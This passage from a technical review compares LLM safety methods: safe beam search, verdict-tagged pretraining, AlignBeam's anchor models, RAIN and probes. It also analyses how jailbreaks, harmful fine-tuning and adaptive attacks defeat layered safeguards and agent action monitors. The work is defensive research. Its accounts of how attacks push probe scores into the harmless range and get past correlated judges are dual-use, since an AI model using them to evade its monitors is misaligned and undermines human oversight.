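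The choice of tags and timing made little difference. In the final layer of the base models, the area under the ROC curve stayed between roughly 0.78 and 0.82. At 0.80, a probe scores the harmful text higher in four out of five random pairs of harmful and harmless texts, so these choices changed the outcome for at most about four pairs in a hundred.

Clearer separation inside the model also didn't reliably lead to safer answers. Starting at 0% gave the clearest separation, but under top-k sampling the base and instruction-tuned models were safer with a later start. The probes support the idea that early tags give safe beam search a better signal, but they give little reason to expect tags to protect a model whose decoding doesn't use them.

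An operator could use the tags more simply by sampling as usual and ending the answer when the first tag appears. An ideal predictor writing harmful text would also reproduce the tags, with the first almost always appearing within 100 tokens. A real model would probably produce fewer, since most of its instruction-tuning data had none. Sam and colleagues recorded answers that ended at a tag, but only for safe beam search.

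### Training a model to judge its own text

Li and colleagues developed a method that puts the judgement into the text itself and needs no special decoding. They call it Safety Reflection Pretraining, and Li and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. They prepare the training data as follows:

1. Split each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words, without breaking sentences where possible.
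2. Have a small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, judge each segment.
3. Insert the verdict after the segment, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence.
4. After an "Unsafe" verdict, add the token that marks the end of a text.
5. For instruction tuning, add verdicts to the answers in the same way and begin each answer with a verdict on the request.

The model learns to write these verdicts as it generates an answer, and to stop after a verdict of unsafe. If it misjudges the request, it can still stop after the first segment. By then the user may have read up to 100 words of harmful text, unless the operator holds the answer back.

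Li and colleagues argue that randomly placed tags teach this behaviour poorly, because a tag can come before the harmful passage it should mark. Safe beam search can still use these tags, but random placement never gives the model an explicit "safe" verdict or a regular point at which to judge what it has written. Li and colleagues therefore consider the tags much less effective without safe beam search, though they don't report a separate test of tagged models with and without it.

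The paper compares three models. The first has 1.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text with verdicts. The second is a standard model pretrained on the same text without verdicts, and the third is SafeLM, the published model of Maini and colleagues. All three refused nearly all plain harmful requests. The model with verdicts had the lowest attack success rates when attackers supplied the start of an answer or used GCG. It can still judge the text that follows a harmful opening, which addresses the weakness of safety training that acts only on the first few tokens.

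#### How much comes from pretraining?

Li and colleagues also trained a model that learned the verdicts only after pretraining. This comparison is useful because it changes when the model learns the verdicts but not how it uses them.

| When the model learned verdicts | Unsafe answers it caught | Share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining only | 80.35% | 97.75% |
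| During and after pretraining | 91.22% | 94.89% |

Pretraining cut the share of missed unsafe answers by more than half, from 19.65% to 8.78%. For every 1,000 unsafe answers in the test, the model with pretraining caught about 108 more, but it wrongly flagged about 49 safe answers, compared with 18 without pretraining.

The advantage held for models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. It may shrink in larger models, because the models that learned verdicts only after pretraining improved quickly with size. Li and colleagues suggest that a large model might need the verdicts in only the later part of its pretraining data.

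Both models stayed safe after benign fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data contained harmful answers, the model that had learned to write verdicts only after pretraining soon stopped writing them, while the other model kept writing them for longer.

#### The provider's part in the protection

These fine-tuning results assume that a provider controls how the model is trained and run. The provider mixes about 30 of the original instruction-tuning examples into the customer's data. At run time, it ends the prompt with the marker that opens a verdict, so the model has to begin by judging the request. The standard model and SafeLM also got the extra examples, but not the marker, which they weren't trained to use.

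| Fine-tuning data | Attack success with both safeguards | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful answers | 7.00% | 79.50% |

Without the safeguards, the verdicts gave little protection against harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues removed both safeguards together, so it is unknown how much each one contributes. The marker changes the text the model reads, as a system prompt does, but not the decoding rule. Some of the protection may therefore depend on what the operator does at run time, even though the model needs no special search.

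The 20.75% after mathematics training and the 23.0% that Maini and colleagues measured for safety pretraining don't show which method works better, because the studies used different harmful requests, judges, pretraining data and amounts of fine-tuning. MedSafetyWorld offers a cleaner comparison of data measures. In that study, adding verdicts to the filtered data cut attack success from 30.6% to 7.6% when the attacker wrote the start of the answer, and from 43.2% to 2.2% after benign fine-tuning. Accuracy on harmless questions was 75.00%.

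#### An outside test of safe beam search

Li and colleagues also tested safe beam search on SafeLM after fine-tuning it on harmful answers. The attack success rate was above 75% with ordinary decoding and still above 60% with safe beam search. This is a much harsher test than fine-tuning on school mathematics, because it directly trains the model to comply with harmful requests and may leave few refusals for the search to choose.

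The result may also understate the method's benefit, because the published SafeLM chat model may have had no tag training. If Li and colleagues used those weights, the search could have been discarding half of its candidates at each step based on a tag probability that didn't indicate harm. A fair repetition would need to use a model known to have had tag training and check, before any attack, that its tag probability is higher for harmful text than for safe text.

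## Do decoding-time methods work on models without safety training?

Safe beam search ranks candidates by the probability of the harmfulness tag, so it cannot work on a model that was never trained with the tag. In the closest test so far, Maini and colleagues took a model with standard pretraining and introduced the tag only during instruction tuning. After benign fine-tuning on school mathematics, this model's attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for a model pretrained with the tag.

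Even the late-tagged model had some safety training, because its instruction tuning included refusals. The test therefore covers only the absence of safety pretraining. Methods that need no tag allow a more direct test, and researchers have tried several on base models.

### Adding the tag late

Maini and colleagues don't say which decoding method they used for either model in this comparison. The 8% was probably measured with safe beam search, since they report 8.3% elsewhere for safety pretraining with the search and 23.0% without it. The 30% could have been measured with or without the search.

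If the late-tagged model also used safe beam search, the late tag and the search together lowered the attack success rate from the standard model's 38.8% to about 30%, a reduction of slightly under a quarter. With safety pretraining, switching to the tagged model and the search removed almost two thirds of successful attacks. In that case, the search would work without safety pretraining, but only weakly. If the late-tagged model used ordinary decoding, the comparison gives no information about the search, because the two models differed in both decoding and tags.

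The two models probably also differed in their pretraining data. The 8% model seems to have been trained on rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral education texts, none of which the standard model had. Those measures lowered the attack success rate by 15.8 points under ordinary decoding, so the timing of the tag may explain much less of the 22-point gap than the comparison suggests.

Maini and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning doesn't remove the unsafe behaviour a model learns in pretraining, even when the tuning data contain the tag. They argue that adding the tag this late has only a superficial effect, which benign fine-tuning easily undoes.

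Alternatively, the late-tagged model may have been trained on too few tagged examples to detect harmful text well. Its training apparently used the group's usual recipe, which tags a tenth of the completions from one safety dataset. An early-tagged model is trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, with the tag appearing in harmful text throughout. If the late-tagged model's tag probabilities hardly distinguish harmful from harmless text, the search discards refusals almost as often as harmful answers. The mathematics training could make those probabilities even less reliable.

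Sam and colleagues found that safe beam search worked best when tags were introduced earliest, which gives this second explanation some support. But even their model with the latest start had far more training with tags than instruction tuning provides. Measuring how well the late-tagged model's tag probability separates harmful answers from safe ones would help to decide between the explanations. If it separates them well, a shortage of safe candidates is the more likely problem.

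### Borrowing refusals from a smaller model

AlignBeam needs no tag and leaves the main model unchanged. Chawla and colleagues published it in June 2026. Its anchor is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model with 3 billion weights. SafeDecoding can mix an anchor's probabilities into the main model's only if the two share a vocabulary, whereas AlignBeam translates between vocabularies. It works as follows:

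1. Take the anchor's 50 most probable next tokens and convert each one to text.
2. Look up that text in the main model's vocabulary. Keep it if it forms exactly one token there, and otherwise drop it.
3. Give each remaining token the score α × (anchor's probability) + (1 − α) × (main model's probability), with α = 0.5, and rescale the scores to sum to one.
4. Start three answers with the three highest-scoring tokens. Extend each by five more tokens, mixing the probabilities in the same way and always taking the top token.
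5. Let the main model finish all three answers without the anchor.
6. Have a judge rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and return the safest.

About 12% of the anchor model's tokens have no single-token translation when the other model is from a different family. The judge is a second copy of the anchor model.

For example, the main model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "I" 0.05, while the anchor gives them 0.02 and 0.85. At α = 0.5, the mixed scores are 0.31 for "Sure" and 0.45 for "I", so the leading answer starts towards a refusal. "I" overtakes "Sure" once α exceeds about 0.4. Unlike SafeDecoding, AlignBeam only averages the two models' probabilities and never goes beyond the anchor's. If a jailbreak also makes the anchor likely to comply, mixing in the anchor's probabilities does little to produce a refusal.

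Two other rules affect the results. If all three answers score above 2.5 for harm, AlignBeam still returns the least harmful one. If an answer opens with a standard refusal, the main model can write only about 20 more tokens. Chawla and colleagues added this limit because base models have no training in what should follow a refusal and tend to make things up. The limit also leaves the model little room to refuse and then comply.

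### AlignBeam's results

The *ALIGNBEAM* conference abstract mentions seven pairs of main model and anchor, while the full paper has five main pairs and treats other models separately. Chawla and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 22 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". Separate judges decided whether each answer was harmful, which gives an attack success rate. Each table cell shows the result without AlignBeam, then with it.

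| Main model | Refusals, AdvBench | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, HarmBench | Refusals, WildJailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 17.5% → 94.4% | 47.5% → 1.7% | 50.9% → 8.4% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| MedLlama-3-8B (medical) | 40.2% → 91.7% | 40.8% → 1.0% | 64.7% → 11.4% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B (financial) | 29.6% → 94.8% | 21.5% → 1.9% | 35.9% → 9.0% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
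| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct (mathematical) | 11.2% → 80.6% | 53.1% → 8.7% | 58.1% → 15.0% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (general) | 91.9% → 95.8% | 4.4% → 0.6% | 19.2% → 10.2% | 16.1% → 20.9% |

The clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B, a base model that rarely refuses. AlignBeam made it refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, but also raised refusals from 11.0% to 22.3% on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With the same small anchor, AlignBeam raised Llama-3.1-70B's refusals on AdvBench from 16.4% to 87.3%.

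The rise in refusals overstates how much harm AlignBeam prevents. On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose by 77 points, but attack success fell by only 46. Many of the base model's original answers were neither refusals nor harmful, because they were repetitive or made no sense. Such answers give an attacker nothing useful, so the fall in attack success is the better measure of harm prevented. Chawla and colleagues instead regard the rise in refusals as a lower bound on the safety gain, because they think nonsense makes the base model look safer than it is.

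Another test gave the medical model 900 harmful medical requests written in clinical or academic language, such as requests about misusing prescriptions. The share of answers the judge found unsafe fell from 22.7% to 3.2%. The measured refusal rate rose only from 15.3% to 34.4%, partly because the list of phrases used to detect refusals missed many that were in clinical language.

The medical and financial models may have weak safety because they never had much safety training. Chawla and colleagues attribute it to the models' specialist training, but both models refused more AdvBench requests unaided than the plain Llama base model did.

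#### Disguised requests

AlignBeam did little on WildJailbreak, whose prompts use several sentences to disguise a harmful request. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the harm comes after the few tokens the anchor influences. The anchor may also comply with many of the disguised requests itself, in which case mixing over more tokens wouldn't help.

The financial model even refused fewer of these prompts with AlignBeam. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the anchor declines politely in phrases that aren't on the list. They write that the judge's safety score rose, but their table shows it fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

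They also ran AlignBeam on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the same model, which has had extensive safety training. This completes the four arms of the experiment. The table shows the share of prompts that the judges scored as handled safely.

| Main model | HarmBench, alone | HarmBench, with AlignBeam | WildJailbreak, alone | WildJailbreak, with AlignBeam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
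| Llama-3.1-8B base | 49.1% | 91.6% | 21.5% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.2% | 95.2% | 62.2% | 52.0% |

The base model with a borrowed anchor was nearly as safe as the safety-trained model on plain requests but remained far behind on disguised ones. AlignBeam did not make the safety-trained model any safer on HarmBench and made it less safe on WildJailbreak, perhaps because the small anchor was worse than the main model at judging disguised requests. AlignBeam can therefore protect a model without safety training against plain requests, but this experiment gives no evidence that it adds protection to a well-trained model.

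### How much comes from the anchor?

Chawla and colleagues varied the number of tokens over which they mixed the two models' probabilities. They used Llama-3.1-8B and a stronger α of 0.85.

| Mixed tokens | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AlignBeam | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| 0 | 30.4% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 77.8% |
| 6 | 93.5% | 80.8% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 79.6% |

Mixing three tokens gives nearly all of the gain, which fits the finding that the opening of an answer largely determines whether the rest is a refusal. The exception is the mathematical model, which sometimes refused and then complied even with 20 mixed tokens.

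With six mixed tokens, the combined refusal rate on AdvBench and HarmBench rose with the mixing weight α, from 38.0% at 0.10 to 75.8% at 0.25 and 91.0% at 0.50, but higher weights did not raise it further.

A second experiment replaced the anchor with its base version, which has the same size but no safety training.

| Requests | No AlignBeam | Untrained anchor | Safety-trained anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
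| AdvBench | 17.5% | 69.4% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench, standard | 15.0% | 52.1% | 79.6% |
| HarmBench, with added context | 8.1% | 38.7% | 79.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9% | 35.2% | 61.4% |

The untrained anchor raised refusals by 24 to 52 points, and the trained one added another 25 to 40. Most of the 52-point gain must come from mixing in the untrained anchor's probabilities. In Chawla and colleagues' other experiment, AlignBeam used no mixed tokens but still started three answers and let the judge choose, and refusals on AdvBench rose by only 13 points. This contradicts their explanation that the first gain comes from beam search alone, so that search and safety training each contribute about half.

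A model without safety training can still produce refusals if its pretraining text contained them. Qwen3-8B-Base, from the same family as the anchor, refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests on its own. If the smaller Qwen base model behaves similarly, the "untrained" anchor was passing on refusals it had learned in pretraining. The two base models' refusal rates also differ widely, so a base model can't be assumed to lack safety behaviour.

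The anchor's instructions may also have helped. In the main experiments, Chawla and colleagues gave the anchor a two-line safety prompt. The safety-trained anchor produced refusals to 80.2% of HarmBench requests with this prompt and 66.5% without it. A 45-line prompt also gave 66.5%, but the judge rated those answers as safe as the ones produced with the short prompt, so part of the difference in refusal rates comes from how the answers were worded.

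The judge matters less. When AlignBeam returned the highest-scoring answer without using the judge, refusals on AdvBench rose slightly, from 94.4% to 97.9%. That test used the safety-trained anchor. With the untrained anchor, the judge was the only safety-trained model and may have contributed more.

#### A weaker anchor weakens every method

Chawla and colleagues also compared four methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, using a large and a small safety-trained anchor. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 52.7% without a defence.

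| Method | Anchor with 7 billion weights | Anchor with 0.5 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlignBeam | 1.8% | 19.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.2% | 36.5% |
| Proxy tuning | 11.4% | 37.7% |
| SafeDecoding | 12.6% | 40.7% |

All four methods made the base model safer, but all four did much worse with the small anchor. With the large anchor, the choice of method changed the rate by at most 11 points, while switching to the small anchor raised it by 18 to 32 points. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the quality of the anchor's safety training matters more than the anchor's size, but the comparison can't establish this because the smaller anchor also behaved less safely.

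### Can a model judge itself without safety training?

RAIN, the rewinding method, uses the model's ratings of its own text instead of an anchor or an outside judge. In *RAIN*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) applied it to base models from the LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families, which had no safety tuning. The model rates the assistant's response by answering a written question about whether it is harmful or harmless. It answers twice, with the order of the options swapped, to cancel out any preference for the first or second option.

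This works only if the model can answer the question better than chance. Suppose a share *h* of its answers is harmful, it rates both kinds correctly with probability *a*, and a simple filter keeps only the answers it rates as harmless. The share of kept answers that really are harmless is

(1 − *h*)*a* / [(1 − *h*)*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)]

With *a* = 0.5, this equals 1 − *h*, the same share as without any filter. The ratings don't help unless they draw on some source of knowledge about what counts as harmful.

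Li and colleagues measured how often each model's ratings agreed with GPT-4's, which gives a value for *a*. The table compares the formula with their results on a dataset of sensitive questions.

| Base model | Rating accuracy | Harmless answers, ordinary decoding | Predicted for the simple filter | Measured with RAIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 82.4% | 86.6% |
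| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% |

The prediction is close to RAIN's results, although RAIN is more elaborate than a filter. RAIN does slightly better than predicted in each case, probably because it combines many ratings and uses them to guide its search. The formula also assumes that the model makes mistakes equally often on harmful and harmless answers, which may not be true.

Generating more answers does little to make up for a model's poor ratings of them. Li and colleagues had each model write 500 answers and choose the one it rated highest. The share of harmless answers stayed at 64.4% for LLaMA 7B and rose to 88.1% for LLaMA 30B, which was still well below the share with RAIN.

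Rating accuracy grew with size, from 52% for the smallest LLaMA 2 model to 98% for the 70-billion-weight model. RAIN gave no improvement on GPT-neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. The safe beam search studies used models in this range, with 1.7 billion weights. Tagged pretraining may therefore teach a small model to recognise harm in a way that larger models learn from ordinary text. But GPT-neo is an old model family, and a modern model of the same size might rate its answers better.

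Ten people judged 89.5% of LLaMA 2 13B's answers harmless with ordinary decoding and 96.6% with RAIN. GPT-4 gave similar figures of 91.1% and 98.3%, so these results don't depend entirely on its judgements. The questions were sensitive but contained no jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a base model can detect harm when a prompt disguises it.

Chawla and colleagues argue that RAIN needs a "safety prior" in the main model and that specialist fine-tuning removes it. The LLaMA results support the need for a prior if the term means an ability to recognise harm, but contradict it if the term means safety training. The claim that fine-tuning removes the prior remains a conjecture, since a specialist that no longer refuses might still recognise harmful text. RAIN would probably do little for their Llama-3.1-8B base model in any case if that model rates its own answers no better than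 LLaMA 7B did.

### Does the safety training only move elsewhere?

Chawla and colleagues write that safety can be "loaned at inference time" from a separate model. This suggests that decoding methods in general move safety training elsewhere but never replace it. Several methods fit this pattern. In AlignBeam, proxy tuning and SafeDecoding, the refusals come from the anchor model's training, and InferenceGuard relies on a separately trained cost model. Developers who use these methods avoid retraining the main model, but someone still has to train the helper model.

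Decoding-time methods don't always need a safety-trained helper. RAIN made LLaMA 30B safer without one, using what the model had learned in pretraining and a question that the researchers wrote.

An even simpler method is to start every answer with a fixed refusal phrase. When Qi and colleagues did this with base models and their safety-trained versions, the gap in safety between them shrank considerably. Chawla and colleagues tried the phrase "I cannot comply with that request because" on Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with AlignBeam.

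| Refusals | Fixed phrase | AlignBeam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 97.7% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench, standard | 82.0% | 79.6% |
| HarmBench, with added context | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 63.0% | 61.4% |

The phrase did slightly better on all four sets, without an anchor or a judge. However, it contains no information about which requests are harmful. Using it on every request should make the model refuse harmless ones too, so it wouldn't work alone if the model had to stay equally helpful. Applying it selectively requires a classifier, which needs some source of information about harm.

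With the phrase "I cannot", only 29.0% of harmless requests counted as refused, close to AlignBeam's 26.0%. The phrase is one of the 22 that mark a refusal, so every answer should have counted as refused if the scoring included the opening. The researchers must have scored only the text after the opening or applied the phrase in some other way. Either way, the 29.0% is weak evidence that the phrase leaves the model helpful.

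Written rules alone worked poorly. A safety prompt for the base model Llama-3.1-8B lowered its combined refusal rate on AdvBench and HarmBench from 16.9% to 14.3%, although it raised the rate on Sorry-Bench from 10.9% to 15.2%. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so they treat a rule in the prompt as more text to continue. Starting the answer with a refusal works much better because these models are good at continuing text. ROSE, which uses written instructions and no safety-trained helper, slightly improved Alpaca's score on a safety test, but Alpaca had already learned to follow instructions.

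Decoding-time methods therefore don't always depend on safety training. They need a way to recognise harm and an acceptable continuation to choose instead. Safety training of the main model or a helper model can provide both, but so can ordinary pretraining if the model is large enough or its training text contains enough refusals. The large gains on small models with little safety behaviour of their own, such as Llama-3.1-8B, came from a safety-trained helper or from a fixed phrase used whether or not the request was harmful.

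## When do both layers fail together?

A harmful answer reaches the user only if safety training and the decoding method both fail on the same request. If training fails on 10% of harmful requests and the decoding method misses 10% of harmful answers, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect 1% to get through. That is correct only if the decoding method does equally well on the requests that defeat the training. The general rule is

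P(both fail) = P(training fails) × P(decoder fails | training has failed)

where the bar means "given that". The last term is the conditional failure rate, and it can be much higher than the decoder's overall failure rate.

### Why the overall miss rate can mislead

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 harmful requests defeat the safety training. The decoding method, tested by itself on a model that would otherwise answer all 1,000, misses 100.

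| Requests the decoder misses | Where training fails (100) | Where training works (900) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Shared failures | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The decoder misses 10% overall in both rows. But with shared failures, it misses 60% of the requests that defeat the training, so 6% of all requests get through instead of 1%. The decoder is still worth having because it cuts harmful answers from 10% to 6%, but its benefit would look much larger if it were tested alone.

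Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same rule using the correlation ρ between the two failures, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' overall failure rates:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Multiplying the two rates is the special case ρ = 0. In the lower row of the table, ρ is about 0.56.

AlignBeam is one of the few methods with results for all four arms, so it allows a rough comparison on real models. Chawla and colleagues ran it on the base model Llama-3.1-8B and on the safety-trained version. The table shows the number of harmful answers with AlignBeam as a share of the number without it.

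| Requests | Base model | Safety-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 17% | 100% |
| Sorry-Bench | 39% | 85% |
| WildJailbreak | 89% | 127% |

On Sorry-Bench, the base model gave 39% as many harmful answers with AlignBeam as without it, while the safety-trained model gave 85% as many. The requests that got past the training were evidently harder for AlignBeam too. These percentages are net figures and can exceed 100%, because AlignBeam can also turn safe answers into harmful ones. Sorry-Bench is better evidence than HarmBench here, because the HarmBench figure for the safety-trained model rests on only eight harmful answers.

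### Some requests are hard for every layer

Two layers that work in unrelated ways can still fail together if the same requests are hard for both. Suppose half of all harmful requests are hard to defend against, and each layer fails on 20% of those and on none of the others. Each layer then fails on 10% of harmful requests overall. Even if the layers fail independently within the hard half, both fail on 4% of it, which is 2% of all harmful requests. Multiplying the overall failure rates would predict 1%.

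Alotaibi and Ahmed found that such differences in difficulty explain most of the overlap between real safeguards. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, one at a time, and attacked each with 100 harmful requests, using an automatic search for prompts that would get past it. None of the seven changes how the model picks tokens, but several use signals that decoding methods also use, such as those from a separate guard model and from probes on the model's activations.

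Excluding the guard model, the average correlation between two safeguards' failures was 0.585. This isn't strong evidence of shared weaknesses by itself, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the undefended model, the two runs had a correlation of 0.620. Adjusting for how often the undefended model answered each request lowered the average correlation between safeguards to 0.171.

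The remaining overlap may come from shared mechanisms, but the experiment can't establish this. It also compares failures by request rather than by prompt, because the attack generated a new prompt for each safeguard. Two safeguards could both fail on the same request even if each would have caught the prompt that defeated the other.

The cause of joint failures affects how an operator can reduce the risk, but not how large the risk is today, since the formula gives the same result either way. A different signal should help if both layers rely on the same faulty one, but it may also fail if the requests are simply hard.

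### Two layers in one model

Safe beam search should be more likely than most methods to share failures with safety training, because the same weights produce both the refusals and the tag probability. If a disguised request looks harmless to the model, the model is unlikely to refuse it or to assign the tag a high probability, so both layers are likely to fail.

Training can also fail when the model recognises the harm but a jailbreak has made it likely to comply anyway. A signal from the same weights could still detect the harm. SafeProbing, which measures how likely the model is to add a warning to its own answer, provides evidence of this. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

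| Requests | Harmful answers, no defence | With SafeProbing | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven jailbreaks, average | 69.0% | 4.9% | 7% |
| HEx-PHI, plain requests | 13.8% | 9.0% | 65% |

SafeProbing caught nearly all the harmful answers that jailbreaks produced, but only about a third of those that the model gave to plain requests. Mistral showed the same pattern, with 2% of harmful answers remaining for jailbreaks and 20% for the plain requests in HEx-PHI. This may be because a model with safety training answers a plain harmful request mainly when it doesn't detect the harm, so its own warning signal is weak too. Alternatively, the judge, Llama Guard, may have wrongly flagged some harmless HEx-PHI answers.

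These tests used a fine-tuned copy of the model as the checker, but Qwen's original weights worked almost as well. Layers that share weights therefore don't necessarily fail together, at least when the attacker hasn't designed the prompt to defeat the signal.

The activation probes in the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed did much worse. A probe on a middle layer of Vicuna separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93. It blocked 89% of ordinary harmful prompts but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the automatic search, because the attack had moved the probe's scores into the range for harmless text. On Llama 2 Chat, which has more safety training, the same kind of probe blocked 49% of the fluent prompts.

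This probe read the prompt, whereas SafeProbing reads the answer as the model writes it. A prompt can disguise its purpose, but a harmful answer must eventually contain the harmful content to be useful. The tag probability depends on both the prompt and the answer so far, so at the start of an answer, when finding a refusal matters most for safe beam search, it depends almost entirely on the prompt.

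#### Shared labels

The two layers in safety pretraining also learn from the same labels. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web texts for harm using a written rubric. They trained a small classifier on those scores, gave the same rubric to a larger language model, and kept the higher of the two models' scores for each text. They used this score to decide which texts to rewrite, turn into refusal dialogues or tag.

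If both rating models score a harmful text as safe, the text stays in the training data unchanged. The data then contains no rewritten version of the text, no refusal based on it and no tag, so neither layer learns that the content is harmful. Using the higher of the two scores helps when only one rating model misses the harm, but it can't correct a gap in their shared rubric.

Instruction tuning may fill some of these gaps because its refusals come from other datasets, but that would be hard to tell from the published tests of the model's internal representations. Sam and colleagues used the same kind of GPT-4o-mini scores to measure how well their models separate safe from harmful text, so harmful text that the rubric misses would count as safe in the test too.

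#### Shared damage from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights that both layers depend on. If it weakens both layers, the increases in their failure rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning raises the safety training's failure rate from 1% to 20%, and the decoder's failure rate on the requests that training misses from 10% to 40%. The share of harmful requests that get through both layers then rises from 0.1% to 8%, an 80-fold increase, compared with 20-fold for training alone.

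The measured results give little sign that mathematics training damaged safe beam search in this way. The search failed to remove 40% of the harmful answers from the safety-pretrained base model and 36% from the same model after mathematics training. If these shares approximate the conditional failure rate, the fine-tuning mainly damaged the model's refusals, and the tag probabilities still ranked candidates about as well as before.

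The comparison is rough because the base model was evaluated on a different test and the models differed in more than decoding. It also covers only plain requests and harmless fine-tuning data. Training on harmful answers could do more damage to both layers, since it makes refusals rarer among the candidates and shows the model harmful text without tags.

### A signal from a separate model

A separate model has its own weights and usually its own training data, so a prompt that defeats the main model won't necessarily defeat the separate one. The 8-billion-weight guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study fits this expectation. The table compares it with the middle-layer probe on Vicuna. "Attack string" means one fixed string added to every request.

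| | Plain requests | Attack string | Fluent attack prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, no safeguard | 7% | 32% | 74% |
| Prompts the guard model let through | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Prompts the probe let through | 11% | 78% | 100% |

As the attacks on Vicuna became more successful, the probe let more prompts through, while the guard model's rate hardly changed. That steady rate is roughly what would be expected if the guard model failed independently of Vicuna. The guard model kept the attack success rate down to 3% even when the attacker searched for prompts that would get past it. The other six safeguards left the rate between 65% and 75%. The automatic judge made too many errors to rank those six reliably, but its errors were far too few to account for the gap between 3% and 74%.

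The guard model did worse against a second attack, in which another language model rewrote the prompts. This attack succeeded 19% of the time with only a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget. A low failure rate against one attack is therefore weak evidence of protection against another, even when the guard is a separate model.

Separate models can also share blind spots. Yang (2026) tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes before it runs. The test set included 560 actions that the safeguards should block. One safeguard used 174 fixed rules to search the text for dangerous patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

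| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected to miss together | Actually missed together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but the two judges' failures were correlated, with each judge missing about half of the actions that the other missed. Yang expresses the protection from each pair as an equivalent number of independent layers, which was 1.2 to 1.6 for any two judges and 1.8 to 2.1 for the rules plus a judge.

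The cause is uncertain here too. Differences in difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the estimation method. The near-independence of the rules also has limits. The rules missed 52.9% of actions from areas they weren't written for. On a different outside set, where every safeguard missed most of the dangerous actions, pairing the rules with a judge gave a result only about midway between independence and complete overlap. No attacker adapted to the safeguards in any of these tests.

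Yang also found that improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions but still caught a few that the judges had let through. By the same reasoning, a decoding method with an excellent score could add nothing to safety training, while one with a mediocre score could be valuable if it catches what the training misses.

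#### AlignBeam on disguised requests

AlignBeam takes its refusals from a separate anchor model, but that model has had the same general kind of safety training as other chat models. This makes WildJailbreak a hard test, because its prompts disguise harmful requests to get past such training. Across Chawla and colleagues' five main models, AlignBeam raised refusals by an average of 53.4 percentage points on the plain requests of AdvBench but only 1.5 points on WildJailbreak, where the financial model's refusals fell by 9.5 points.

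Counting refusals by set phrases makes the result look slightly worse than it was. According to a separate judge, the models handled 31.4% of WildJailbreak prompts safely on average, up from 26.8%. More than two thirds of the prompts still led to harmful answers.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the failure to AlignBeam's short reach, but the anchor may also fail to detect the harm in the disguised prompts. Running the anchor alone on the same prompts would help distinguish between these explanations. A high rate of harmful answers would mean the two models share a weakness.

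### Attackers who know the defence

The conditional failure rate isn't fixed, because an attacker can look for prompts that defeat both layers. For safe beam search, such a prompt would have to make the model comply while keeping the tag probability of the harmful candidates as low as that of refusals. Under ordinary decoding, a prompt only has to make the model comply.

Sam and colleagues tested safe beam search against GCG and optimised the attack strings separately for each model. With safe beam search, the models whose safety measures began after 20% or 60% of pretraining resisted these attacks best, but when those measures began made no noticeable difference with ordinary decoding.

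The training's failure rate was about the same for all these models, but the search's conditional failure rate varied. This is surprising because starting the measures at the beginning of pretraining gave the clearest internal separation between safe and harmful text and the best results for safe beam search in the other tests.

The difference may arise because early tagging ties the model's refusals and its tag probability more closely to the same internal features, so a string that suppresses refusals also suppresses the tag. Nobody has tested this, and with only one pretraining run for each starting point, the difference could also be chance. A simple test would be to measure the tag probability of harmful answers with and without the attack string. A larger drop in the model that started tagging earliest would support the explanation.

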